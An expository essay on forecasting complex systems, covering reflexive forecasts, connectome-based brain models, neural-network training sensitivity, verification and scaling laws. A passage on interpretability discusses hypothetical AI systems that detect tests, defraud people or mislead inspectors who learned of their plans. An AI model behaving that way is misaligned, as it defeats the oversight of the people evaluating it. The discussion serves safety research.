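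Hayek had made a related complaint in his Nobel Prize lecture two years earlier. He said that the theory linking employment to total spending was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong quantitative support, but that he thought it false and harmful to act on. His reason was that economists can measure only some aspects of an economy, and these may not be the ones that matter.

Lucas wanted economists to model whatever stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the way they form expectations. His argument is much like the one for gears-level models and has the same weakness. The equation with πᵉ predicts correctly only if the 5 and the 0.5 are stable and the economist knows how quickly people's expectations adjust.

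Announcing a forecast may also make it false. If a road authority forecasts a jam, drivers may stay away and prevent it. In "The Predictability of Social Events" (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast and the outcome has upper and lower limits, at least one public forecast will still be right after everyone has reacted to it.

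Say that between 0 and 4,000 cars can use a road in the evening, and that if the authority forecasts F cars, the number that turn up is

A(F) = 3,000 − 0.5F

Without a forecast, 2,600 cars would come. If the authority publishes that figure, only 1,700 come, and the forecast is badly wrong. But if it publishes 2,000, then 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 cars come, and the forecast is right. Such a value is called a fixed point. When the forecast is a single number, a fixed point must exist if the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast rises. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 4,000, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 4,000.

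A correct public forecast may not exist if the number of drivers changes abruptly as the forecast rises. For example, if every driver came when the forecast was 2,000 or less and nearly all stayed away when it was higher, no published number would be correct. A real population is less likely to behave like this because drivers tolerate different amounts of traffic, so the total number who come changes fairly smoothly with the forecast.

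The proof doesn't show how to find the fixed point. An authority that knew the curve A(F) could calculate it, but knowing the curve requires a theory of how drivers react to forecasts, which can't be derived from traffic data collected before there were any forecasts. A simpler method is to publish yesterday's traffic as today's forecast. The table shows the results of this method for the curve above and for a stronger reaction, A(F) = 5,000 − 1.5F, which has the same fixed point of 2,000.

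| Day | Mild reaction: forecast | Cars that came | Strong reaction: forecast | Cars that came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 1,900 | 2,200 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1,900 | 2,050 | 1,700 | 2,450 |
| 3 | 2,050 | 1,975 | 2,450 | 1,325 |
| 4 | 1,975 | 2,013 | 1,325 | 3,013 |

When drivers react mildly, each error is half the size of the last, and the forecasts settle at 2,000. When they react strongly, each error is one and a half times the size of the last, so the authority's corrections make its forecasts worse.

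*Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo and others, 2020) generalised this to models that influence the data on which they will later be scored. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces. It proves that regularly refitting a model to new data, as many organisations do, leads to a single stable model if the data shift little enough in response to changes in the model and the measure of error is well behaved. For a forecast of one number scored by squared error, the shift is small enough if the outcome changes by less than the forecast does, which is why 0.5 works in the table and 1.5 doesn't.

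A forecast that stays accurate after people act on it may still do harm. For example, a bank may charge applicants more if it predicts that they will default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction may come true for people who would have repaid a cheaper loan. There can also be more than one such forecast. If savers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they believe that it is safe, it survives. Either forecast would be correct if published, and a forecaster can't choose between them using only data on the bank's finances.

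## Does a complete wiring diagram tell us what an animal will do?

Social scientists can't list everything that affects a family's future, but neuroscientists can come close to listing every part of a small brain. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and all the synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. In 1986 John White and others published the first nearly complete one, for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. If a full list of parts and connections were enough to predict a complex adaptive system, this worm should be one of the easiest to predict.

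A complete connectome shows which neurons connect to each other, but often not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. It also shows the connections at a single moment, and they change with experience.

### Signals that bypass the wiring

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the effect of stimulating single neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron with a brief pulse of light and recorded the others in the head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

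Directly connected pairs of neurons were more likely than others to pass this test, but many connected pairs reliably showed no response. Signals can also travel through intermediate neurons, so the researchers simulated the whole network, taking the strength of connections from the connectome and their signs from gene activity. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly. But over all pairs, R² was below 0, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

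Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling. They found 53 pairs of neurons that were linked in normal worms but not in the mutants. A neuron called RID, for instance, has few outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would not affect three other types of neuron. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants.

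The mutants' responses matched the wiring better than normal worms' responses did, but still not well, so drifting chemicals can't be the whole explanation. The simulation's other assumptions may be wrong, and a neuron's response to the same stimulus varied between trials, sometimes in sign. The engineered worms were also unusual, moving at about a seventh of the normal speed before the researchers immobilised them.

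Randi and colleagues used the measured responses to simulate an undisturbed worm, and this predicted which neurons tend to be active together better than the anatomical model did. The best version drove the simulated network by stimulating six neurons picked to give good agreement, which may exaggerate the advantage. However, the prediction was for worms other than those used for the map.

### Feeding and grooming in flies

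Predictions from wiring have been more successful in the fruit fly, whose central brain has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated all of it with two equations per neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀))/T

dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is its input. The voltage responds over a time T of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. When a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two if the connection excites, or falls by that amount if it inhibits. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV, and then resets.

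With these values, one incoming spike raises the voltage by at most 0.16 times the jump in g, so a connection would need about 160 synapses for a single spike to make a resting neuron fire. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together. The 0.275 mV was the only free parameter, since the other values came from the connectome, earlier studies of flies and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases.

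When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart. In every run of the simulation, switching on the sugar-sensing neurons activated a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron was activated in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring.

In a broader test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the simulation and, using light, in living flies.

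| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicted that they would** | 10 types | 1 type |
| **Model predicted that they would not** | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 95% of the types, but always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time, because only 14 types had the effect. The model's positive predictions are better evidence, because 10 of the 11 were correct. Across all 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this test.

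Some of those predictions concerned known results, such as which neurons make a fly groom its antennae, and others were new. Biologists had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that activating them would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was very concentrated, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae make 103 and 78 synapses with the same grooming neuron. The model also predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, although both would be expected to from the synapse counts alone, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the simulation, the second group also excited three neurons that inhibited the grooming neuron, a possible explanation that nobody had yet tested in flies.

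The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting a neuron that suppresses feeding. This may be because neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting one has no effect unless it is already receiving other input. The model also failed for Usnea, a cell type that probably releases signalling chemicals like those in the worm.

### Filling the gaps with a task

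A small example shows why unknown properties of neurons can matter so much. Suppose a sensory neuron fires at rate s and excites neurons A and B through 10 and 5 synapses, while A inhibits B through 10. If A's activity is its input times an unknown sensitivity a, then A = 10as, and

input to B = 5s − 10A = 5s(1 − 20a)

B receives net excitation if *a* is below 0.05 and net inhibition if it is above. The wiring is the same in both cases, so we can't predict from the connectome alone whether B will respond.

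Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, estimated such unknowns by assuming that the circuit's function is to detect motion. They built a neural network with the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, a total of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Cells of the same type had the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They then trained the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

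The researchers trained 50 networks from different starting values and compared the ten best with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The median prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32. The networks also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the cells that respond to motion in particular directions.

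Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers also predicted the responses to brightness well, so those predictions hardly needed training on the task. But these networks predicted the responses to motion poorly. Networks trained on the task with only a rough map of which cell types connect did badly on both. To predict the motion detectors' responses, the researchers needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

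Even together, the two did not determine a single mechanism. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. Across the 50 networks, it preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others and no direction in the rest. The average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so networks with the preference reversed did the task almost as well as those with the correct preference. But measuring this cell's preference in a fly would be enough to rule out the wrong networks, and the remaining networks also correctly predicted the behaviour of two neighbouring cell types. Similarly, recording A in the small example would reveal a, and therefore whether B receives net excitation, without recording B.

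In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the general problem by simulating pairs of networks that had the same connectome but neurons with different properties. They found that the wiring often did not determine the networks' activity, but that recordings from a small share of the neurons could be enough to predict the activity of the rest. This is encouraging for researchers who can record only some of an animal's neurons, but a model of a real brain may also lack whole kinds of signal, as the worm model did.

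How densely neurons are connected also matters. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its connections and its task. When neurons had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between real and reconstructed activity was 0.85. With 80%, it was only 0.38, presumably because more connections allow more ways to do the same task. Adding rough measurements of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. Real brains are sparsely connected, which may be one reason the method worked in the fly.

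*FlyHack* (2026), a stress test of Lappalainen and colleagues' networks, found that the set of cells sufficient for a behaviour differed between trained networks. It concluded that the connectome makes rival accounts of a mechanism specific enough to test, but does not show which is correct. A claim about how a fly sees motion therefore needs support from more than one trained network, and preferably also from evidence in real flies.

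### A chip that engineers already understand

These studies test models of brains that nobody fully understands. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip whose workings are known, the MOS 6502. It ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed its 3,510 transistors and traced every connection. Because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, this wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip perfectly.

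Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game happened to need and another did not, so a neuroscientist who announced the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be mistaken. The results would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

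Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of those examined played a direct role in setting it. A search for common patterns of activity found the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory, but did not show how the chip processes information. None of the methods revealed the sequence engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers.

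Someone can predict every voltage in any program by running the simulation, even without knowing what a register is. The engineers' account is enough to predict that a program to add 2 and 3 will produce 5, without following a single transistor. The study therefore shows that someone can have the complete wiring and the exact behaviour of every part and still lack a description of how the parts are organised into working components. It does not show that complete wiring is useless for prediction.

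*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the neuroscientists' methods lacked a theory of function. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that success means producing a summary of the computation that is both faithful and short. The full simulation fails this standard because it isn't short, and a table of the chip's inputs and outputs fails because it leaves out how the chip turns inputs into outputs.

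*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* criticises the practice of removing parts one at a time, because the parts of a network depend on each other. If two neurons can do the same job, removing either one alone has no effect, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Some of the 1,565 apparently unnecessary transistors could be redundant in this way.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from chips, but argue that methods that fail on a simple chip are unlikely to work on a brain. The fly results suggest an exception. The chip uses the same transistors for every game, while a fly has neurons that specialise in tasting sugar or lifting the proboscis. Activating or silencing one cell type is more informative when its circuit does mainly one thing, and biologists had already identified the inputs and outputs of the feeding and grooming circuits.

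### From a circuit to an animal

The fly model predicts what happens when certain sensory neurons fire at a rate that the experimenter has to supply. In a living fly, that rate depends partly on hunger, which changes how strongly the sugar-sensing neurons respond and isn't recorded in the connectome. The model also doesn't represent learning or other internal states, so it can't predict whether a particular fly will feed, groom or fly away in the next minute.

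Other circuits may be as predictable as those for feeding and grooming. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* found that small groups of neurons acted largely independently in a simplified model of the fly's brain. If real brains work like this, researchers could study one circuit without simulating the rest of the brain. But this result also comes from the wiring, and to check it, researchers would have to stimulate neurons in living flies. The effects of changing individual connections are even harder to check because, as the review *Connectomes* notes, researchers can't yet alter single synapses on a large scale in living animals.

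The effect of losing a brain region can also change over time. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe experiments on a region involved in the song of zebra finches. Birds stop singing normally as soon as researchers silence the region, but birds that permanently lose it recover their song. A simulation with fixed connections would predict the same effect in both cases. Predicting the recovery would also require knowing how the rest of the brain adjusts to the loss.

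## Do the limits on predicting complex systems apply to neural networks?

The developers of an artificial neural network have all the facts they would need to simulate it, such as the strength of each connection, whereas neuroscientists usually lack some of these facts about an animal. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) points out that networks consist entirely of mathematics and code, so an exact model of a network is no different from the network itself, whereas a weather model only approximates the atmosphere. He concludes that our ability to predict networks is limited mainly by how hard the networks are to understand.

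Chaos, irreducibility, adaptation and reflexivity might still limit forecasts about neural networks, but which of them apply depends on whether the forecast is about training, one run of the trained network, or a network acting over many steps in an environment.

| Limit | Training | One run | Many steps in an environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Tiny changes near the start lead to a different network | No obstacle, because a forecaster can copy the weights and input exactly | Possible, especially if the environment is chaotic |
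| Irreducibility | No general shortcut to the final weights is known | The cost of running the network is fixed and modest | Possible, because repeated runs can carry out any computation |
| Adaptation | The weights change | The weights stay fixed | The text, the users and other programs change |
| Reflexivity | Possible if forecasts enter the training data | Possible only if the input contains the forecast | Possible whenever the network or people around it learn of the forecast |

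A single run of a network is the easiest to predict. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, notes that a network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Language models seem random mainly because the software that picks each piece of text is designed to sometimes choose less likely pieces. Rounding errors, which can differ between processors, also have a small effect.

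Even if the software picks the most likely piece 99% of the time, the chance that it does so throughout a 1,000-piece answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Someone who copies the software's random numbers as well as the weights can still reproduce the answer exactly, but anyone else has to forecast a distribution of answers.

Reflexivity is easier to avoid with a network than with people. A programmer could build a network that takes a forecast of its own yes-or-no answer as input and gives the opposite answer, so that every forecast it received would be wrong. But a forecast that the network never receives could still be right. Keeping forecasts out of the training data is harder than keeping them out of the input, because developers collect much of that data from the internet.

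### One weight at the start of training

Training a network is much more sensitive to small changes than running it once. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained networks to recognise small photographs. At a chosen point in training, they copied a network, altered the copy slightly, and trained both versions on the same examples in the same order. Without the alteration, the two would have stayed identical. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce different networks.

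The researchers measured the difference in four ways. The simplest was the distance between the two sets of weights, but networks with different weights can behave alike. They therefore also measured the loss barrier, which shows how much worse a mixture of the two networks performs. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error on the training data, the barrier is the largest value of

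ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

for any α between 0 and 1. For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the mixture halfway between them has a loss of 2.1, the barrier is at least 2. A barrier near zero suggests that training has led both networks to the same region of good solutions.

A high barrier can be misleading, because a network's units can appear in a different order without changing what it computes. For example, a network with two hidden units can output max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. Swapping the units doesn't change the output, but averaging the weights of the two versions gives a network whose weights are all zero. So Kwok and colleagues also measured the barrier after reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as they could. This did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions,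 though a better matching method might have lowered it. Their last measure, Angular CKA, compares the activity inside two networks and also showed larger differences after earlier and larger changes.

The same changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the network's initial weights to produce any barrier.

Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially, so this is not chaos in the textbook sense. Errors in the atmosphere also grow no matter when a forecast starts, whereas a network becomes less sensitive to small changes as training goes on. It is therefore much easier to predict which solution a network will reach by examining it shortly after training starts than by using a slightly inaccurate copy of its initial weights.

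The two networks also reached similar accuracy, so a forecast of accuracy could be right for both even if nobody could predict which photographs each would get wrong. Similarly, the average fitness of Lenski's bacteria was easier to forecast than their mutations.

These results may not carry over to large language models. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were generally far more stable when trained on a new task than new networks were. But some language models were less stable the longer their original training had lasted, and the distance between their weights predicted the barrier poorly.

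### Can studying a network beat running it?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the internal computations that produce a trained network's outputs. In a 2022 post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter Park argued that this work is unlikely to make advanced AI systems predictable. He wrote that large networks are more like ecosystems and brains than like planets in orbit. He cited Beckage and colleagues' claim that ecosystems are computationally irreducible. He thought their reasons, such as the difficulty of listing niches in advance, would also apply to an advanced AI system and its environment. If so, the most efficient way to find out what the system will do is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its internals can't provide a shortcut.

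Park thought coarse models, such as those of game theory, could make reliable forecasts in new conditions, but only about a few things. For instance, evolutionary biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about equal numbers of male and female offspring, but he considered such precise successes extremely rare. He therefore favoured simple safety measures, such as limiting what an AI system can do, and testing it in secure conditions like those of a laboratory for dangerous viruses.

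Erik Jenner replied under the post that rough predictions that take little effort might still be possible even if detailed ones are not. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that "it's going to win". Similarly, researchers might find a computation inside an AI system that checks whether the system is still in a test environment. If changing the result made the system start trying to defraud people, the researchers would have learned something important without predicting its every action. Jenner called this example unrealistically optimistic, but said that Park's argument did not rule it out.

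Jenner's reply is right about irreducibility, since a system can be irreducible in detail and still have features that are easy to forecast. The chess example is less helpful for interpretability, because watching AlphaZero play 50 games would also show that it usually wins. Studying the internals has a clearer advantage when running the system is dangerous or uninformative. As Jenner pointed out, it is hard to test whether a system is deceptive without giving it a real opportunity to deceive or a convincing fake one.

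Park agreed that coarse predictions were possible but thought researchers would need luck to extract them quickly. Another commenter objected that finding the kinds of deception people can already imagine would not rule out other dangers, especially those that arise from a system's effects on the world. That is a good reason not to rely on interpretability alone, but tests also can't rule out dangers that people haven't imagined.

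Park also raised a problem of reflexivity. An AI system that learned from its training data how researchers planned to inspect it might be able to mislead them. He proposed keeping such plans off the internet and out of training data, and preventing systems from inspecting their own internals. He offered these measures as precautions and gave no example of a system that had used such knowledge.

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) makes a stronger claim than Park. He argues that nobody can prove a general property of a network over a set of inputs, because a tiny change in the input might completely change the output. He compares a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, he says, we know only that it works in those 120 cases, because no simple theory connects them to any others. Similarly, he says,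 the only complete theory of a network is a list of its weights, which can be used only by running the network on the exact input in question.

The tests are more informative than Worden suggests. If the 120 cases were a random sample of those the program will face, passing them all would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 2.5% of the time, since 0.975¹²⁰ is about 0.05. But passing would be weak evidence about cases unlike those in the sample, and testing is a slow way to find rare failures. It would take about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million runs.

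### Proving what a network will never do

Engineers have proved general properties of neural networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network takes inputs such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and outputs either a recommended turn or "clear of conflict". They proved, for example, that certain networks would never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was close enough and on a collision course.

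Running one of these networks takes only about 13,000 multiplications, one for each weight. But trying 100 values for each of its five inputs would require ten billion runs, and failures could still lie between the values tested. Katz and colleagues instead used the network's internal structure. Each of the 300 hidden units applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A unit is active when it passes a positive number on. Once the active units are specified, the network is linear, and a standard method can check all the inputs that fit that combination at once. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units, but their program could ignore many units while searching.

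Katz and colleagues proved that for certain inputs to a ReLU network, no sufficiently small change would alter its recommendation. These proofs refute Worden's claim that no such theorem is possible. His reason also needs correcting, because a ReLU network's output scores change gradually with its input. A tiny change can switch the recommendation only where two options have almost the same score.

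They also showed that no such method is likely to be fast for every network, because deciding whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check. This problem belongs to it because anyone can check a proposed input by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any one of them would solve every problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

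The proof turns a logic puzzle known to be NP-complete into a question about a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose which letters are true so that every condition holds. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can test this condition by calculating

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If a and b are false and c is true, the sum in the inner brackets is 0, so y = 0 and the condition fails. Otherwise the sum is at least 1, so y = 1. A network can test n conditions like this and add up the results. Its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to find out what the network can output would also solve the puzzle quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is this hard even for networks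 with one hidden layer and one output.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the aircraft networks show that particular cases can be manageable. Researchers have since developed faster programs and compare them in a yearly contest, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. But *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) notes that most verification work covers only small neighbourhoods around known inputs, which may not contain any of the inputs in a test set. Language models pose another difficulty, because nobody knows how to express a rule like "never help with a fraud" as inequalities between numbers, as can easily be done with "never report that the way is clear when an aircraft is close".

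A forecaster may want an average over inputs instead of a guarantee about all of them. If the input to one ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by running the unit on random inputs would take about 21,000 runs for a standard error of 1% of the average.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to whole networks. The method summarises the distribution of activity in each layer by its averages, the correlations between units and sometimes finer details, then uses that summary to calculate the distribution in the next layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it was more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor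 of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare outputs, which sampling is worst at finding.

This is a counterexample to the idea that studying a network's internals can never beat running it. However, the networks had random weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve. Training may create relationships between units that the method would need much more computation to track, and nobody has a simple formula for the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot.

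### What many steps add

Verification becomes harder still when a network's output becomes its next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proved that a network with at most four units in each hidden layer can carry out any computation when run repeatedly in this way. The network stores a string of 0s and 1s as a single number, written in base 4 with 1 for each 0 and 3 for each 1. For example, 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.859. At each step the network reads and changes digits as a simple computer would.

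The difficulty of predicting whether any allowed starting state leads to a forbidden one depends on how many steps the question covers.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can it happen in one run? | NP-complete |
| Can it happen within T steps, with T written as T strokes? | NP-complete |
| Can it happen within T steps, with T written in binary? | NEXP-complete |
| Can it ever happen? | Undecidable |

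The way T is written matters because computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty relative to the length of the question. A question about a million steps needs only twenty digits if T is written in binary, but a million marks if T is written as a tally. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. It has been proved that no method solves NEXP-complete problems in time that grows only as a power of the question's length, but this has not been proved for NP-complete problems.

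These results have the same weakness as the proofs about Rule 110, because they concern networks designed to act as computers. Undecidability also requires numbers with unlimited digits. A standard 32-bit number can hold only about 12 symbols in this code, and a network that stores its state in a fixed number of bits must eventually repeat itself. A language model can store more by writing intermediate results into its text and reading them later, but it can read only a limited amount of text at one time.

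None of this prevents a forecaster from running a copy of the network from a known start for a known number of steps. An AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps, is harder to predict because its inputs also depend on websites, customers and other programs, and a developer can't copy the customers. Park's argument is strongest here, but the same problem affects the testing he recommends. Nobody can make an exact copy of an environment that includes the public, so a test has to use a simplified one, and whoever builds the test has to decide which details matter.

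### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Simplified descriptions work well for gases, but there is less reason to expect them to work for trained networks. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour by following simple rules, as when water molecules form a flowing liquid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes largely from the surroundings, which have shaped the parts through evolution, learning or training. Brains, economies and language models show this second kind. Their parts have been adjusted individually, so a forecaster can't assume that the differences between parts will average out.

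The distinction also helps explain why Wu and colleagues' method works on untrained networks. Random weights all come from the same distribution, so in a wide layer they behave somewhat like the molecules of a gas. Training then adjusts each weight separately.

Many AI researchers call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly in larger models, or if nobody trained the model for it specifically. Krakauer and colleagues require researchers to find a small number of variables inside the network that predict the behaviour, so that the individual weights and activity levels are no longer needed. Other signs of emergence include a reorganisation as the network grows, a compressed representation that the network uses, a new set of basic features, and success on qualitatively different tasks.

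One candidate is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. If the network uses that representation to predict moves, someone could read the board from its activity and predict which moves it will output as legal. Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that the network uses the representation is weak, and cite another study that described the internal model as a large collection of rules of thumb.

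Havlík argues that the abilities of language models are emergent because they belong to the whole network and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single units. This may be a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't help with prediction. Krakauer and colleagues' requirement is more useful because it resembles the test for a good summary of a Markov chain. They are less convincing when they suggest that behaviour "programmed" by extensive training would hardly count as emergent, because whether a few variables are enough to predict a behaviour doesn't depend on how it arose.

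### Advantages over natural systems

Park compared interpretability with the Human Brain Project, an expensive attempt to simulate a brain from its parts, and attributed that project's failure to irreducibility. Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience, replied that the project might have failed because of poor management and inflated goals. He also listed reasons why networks should be much easier to study than brains. The table compares neural networks with the natural systems that have proved hard to predict.

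| What researchers can do | In natural systems | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| Record the complete state | The worm's wiring diagram omits many connection strengths and the chemicals that drift between cells | They can read every weight and the activity of every unit |
| Repeat an event | Lenski had 12 populations and Music Lab had eight worlds, while most histories happen once | They can repeat a run as often as they like from the same start |
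| Change one part | Neuroscientists can't yet alter single synapses on a large scale in living animals | They can change any weight or activity level and leave the rest as it was |
| Study how the system developed | Fossils and frozen samples preserve some stages | They can save a copy at any stage of training, and they know the learning rule and the data |

An experiment that takes months with mice can therefore take minutes with a network. Researchers can also train small networks on simple tasks for practice, or choose designs that are easier to interpret. Park accepted that easier access would help but expected it to speed up progress only moderately. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have since made a related argument against trying to explain large networks mechanism by mechanism.

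Good access to a system is not enough to explain how it works. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with the MOS 6502 chip, yet the methods they borrowed from neuroscience did not reveal how the chip processes information. Nguyen observes that researchers have found reliable regularities in deep learning, such as networks' tendency to forget old material when retrained on new data, but that most apply only in closely related settings. Physicists, by contrast, can use the same law of gravity for a falling stone and the moon.

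The advantages also belong mainly to developers. Outsiders can't read or alter a commercial model's weights if its developer keeps them private, and they often don't know what data it was trained on. They can send the model inputs and record its outputs, but the developer may replace it at any time.

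## What can be forecast about a neural network before it is trained?

Developers can't afford to train many versions of a very large language model and keep the best, so they have to choose its size, data and settings before they know how it will turn out. But they can train much smaller networks in the same way and extrapolate from the results.

### Forecasting the average error

Forecasting before training works best for the loss. A language model's loss is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct piece a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

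A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the loss to the network's size, its training data or the computing power used in training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report that these three quantities are enough to predict the final loss within a family of similar networks. A common form is

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the compute, or number of arithmetic operations in training. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is a floor that no amount of compute would lower. Text has such a floor because even a perfect forecaster could not always tell which word comes next.

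The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains three small models, each with 100 times the compute of the last, and uses them to forecast two larger ones.

| Compute (smallest model = 1) | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 (measured) | |
| 100 | 2.5 (measured) | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 (measured) | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.75 (forecast) | 0.25 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.625 (forecast) | 0.125 |

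Under the formula, every hundredfold increase in compute shrinks the drop in loss by the same factor, here one half. The remaining drops add up to 0.5, so the floor is 1.5 and the fitted curve is L = 2C^(−0.15) + 1.5. A developer who left out the floor and drew a pure power law through the last two measurements would forecast a loss of 1.28 for the largest model, which is below the floor. Small measurement errors also grow in the forecast. If the third model's loss had been 2.02 instead of 2.00, the forecast for the largest would have been 1.68.

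OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early test of this formula on a real model. The company fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using its partial results, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the forecast was very accurate. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because the report gives neither the fitted constants nor the amount of compute.

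OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would write a correct program, using the models that had at most a thousandth of its compute. The formula was

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

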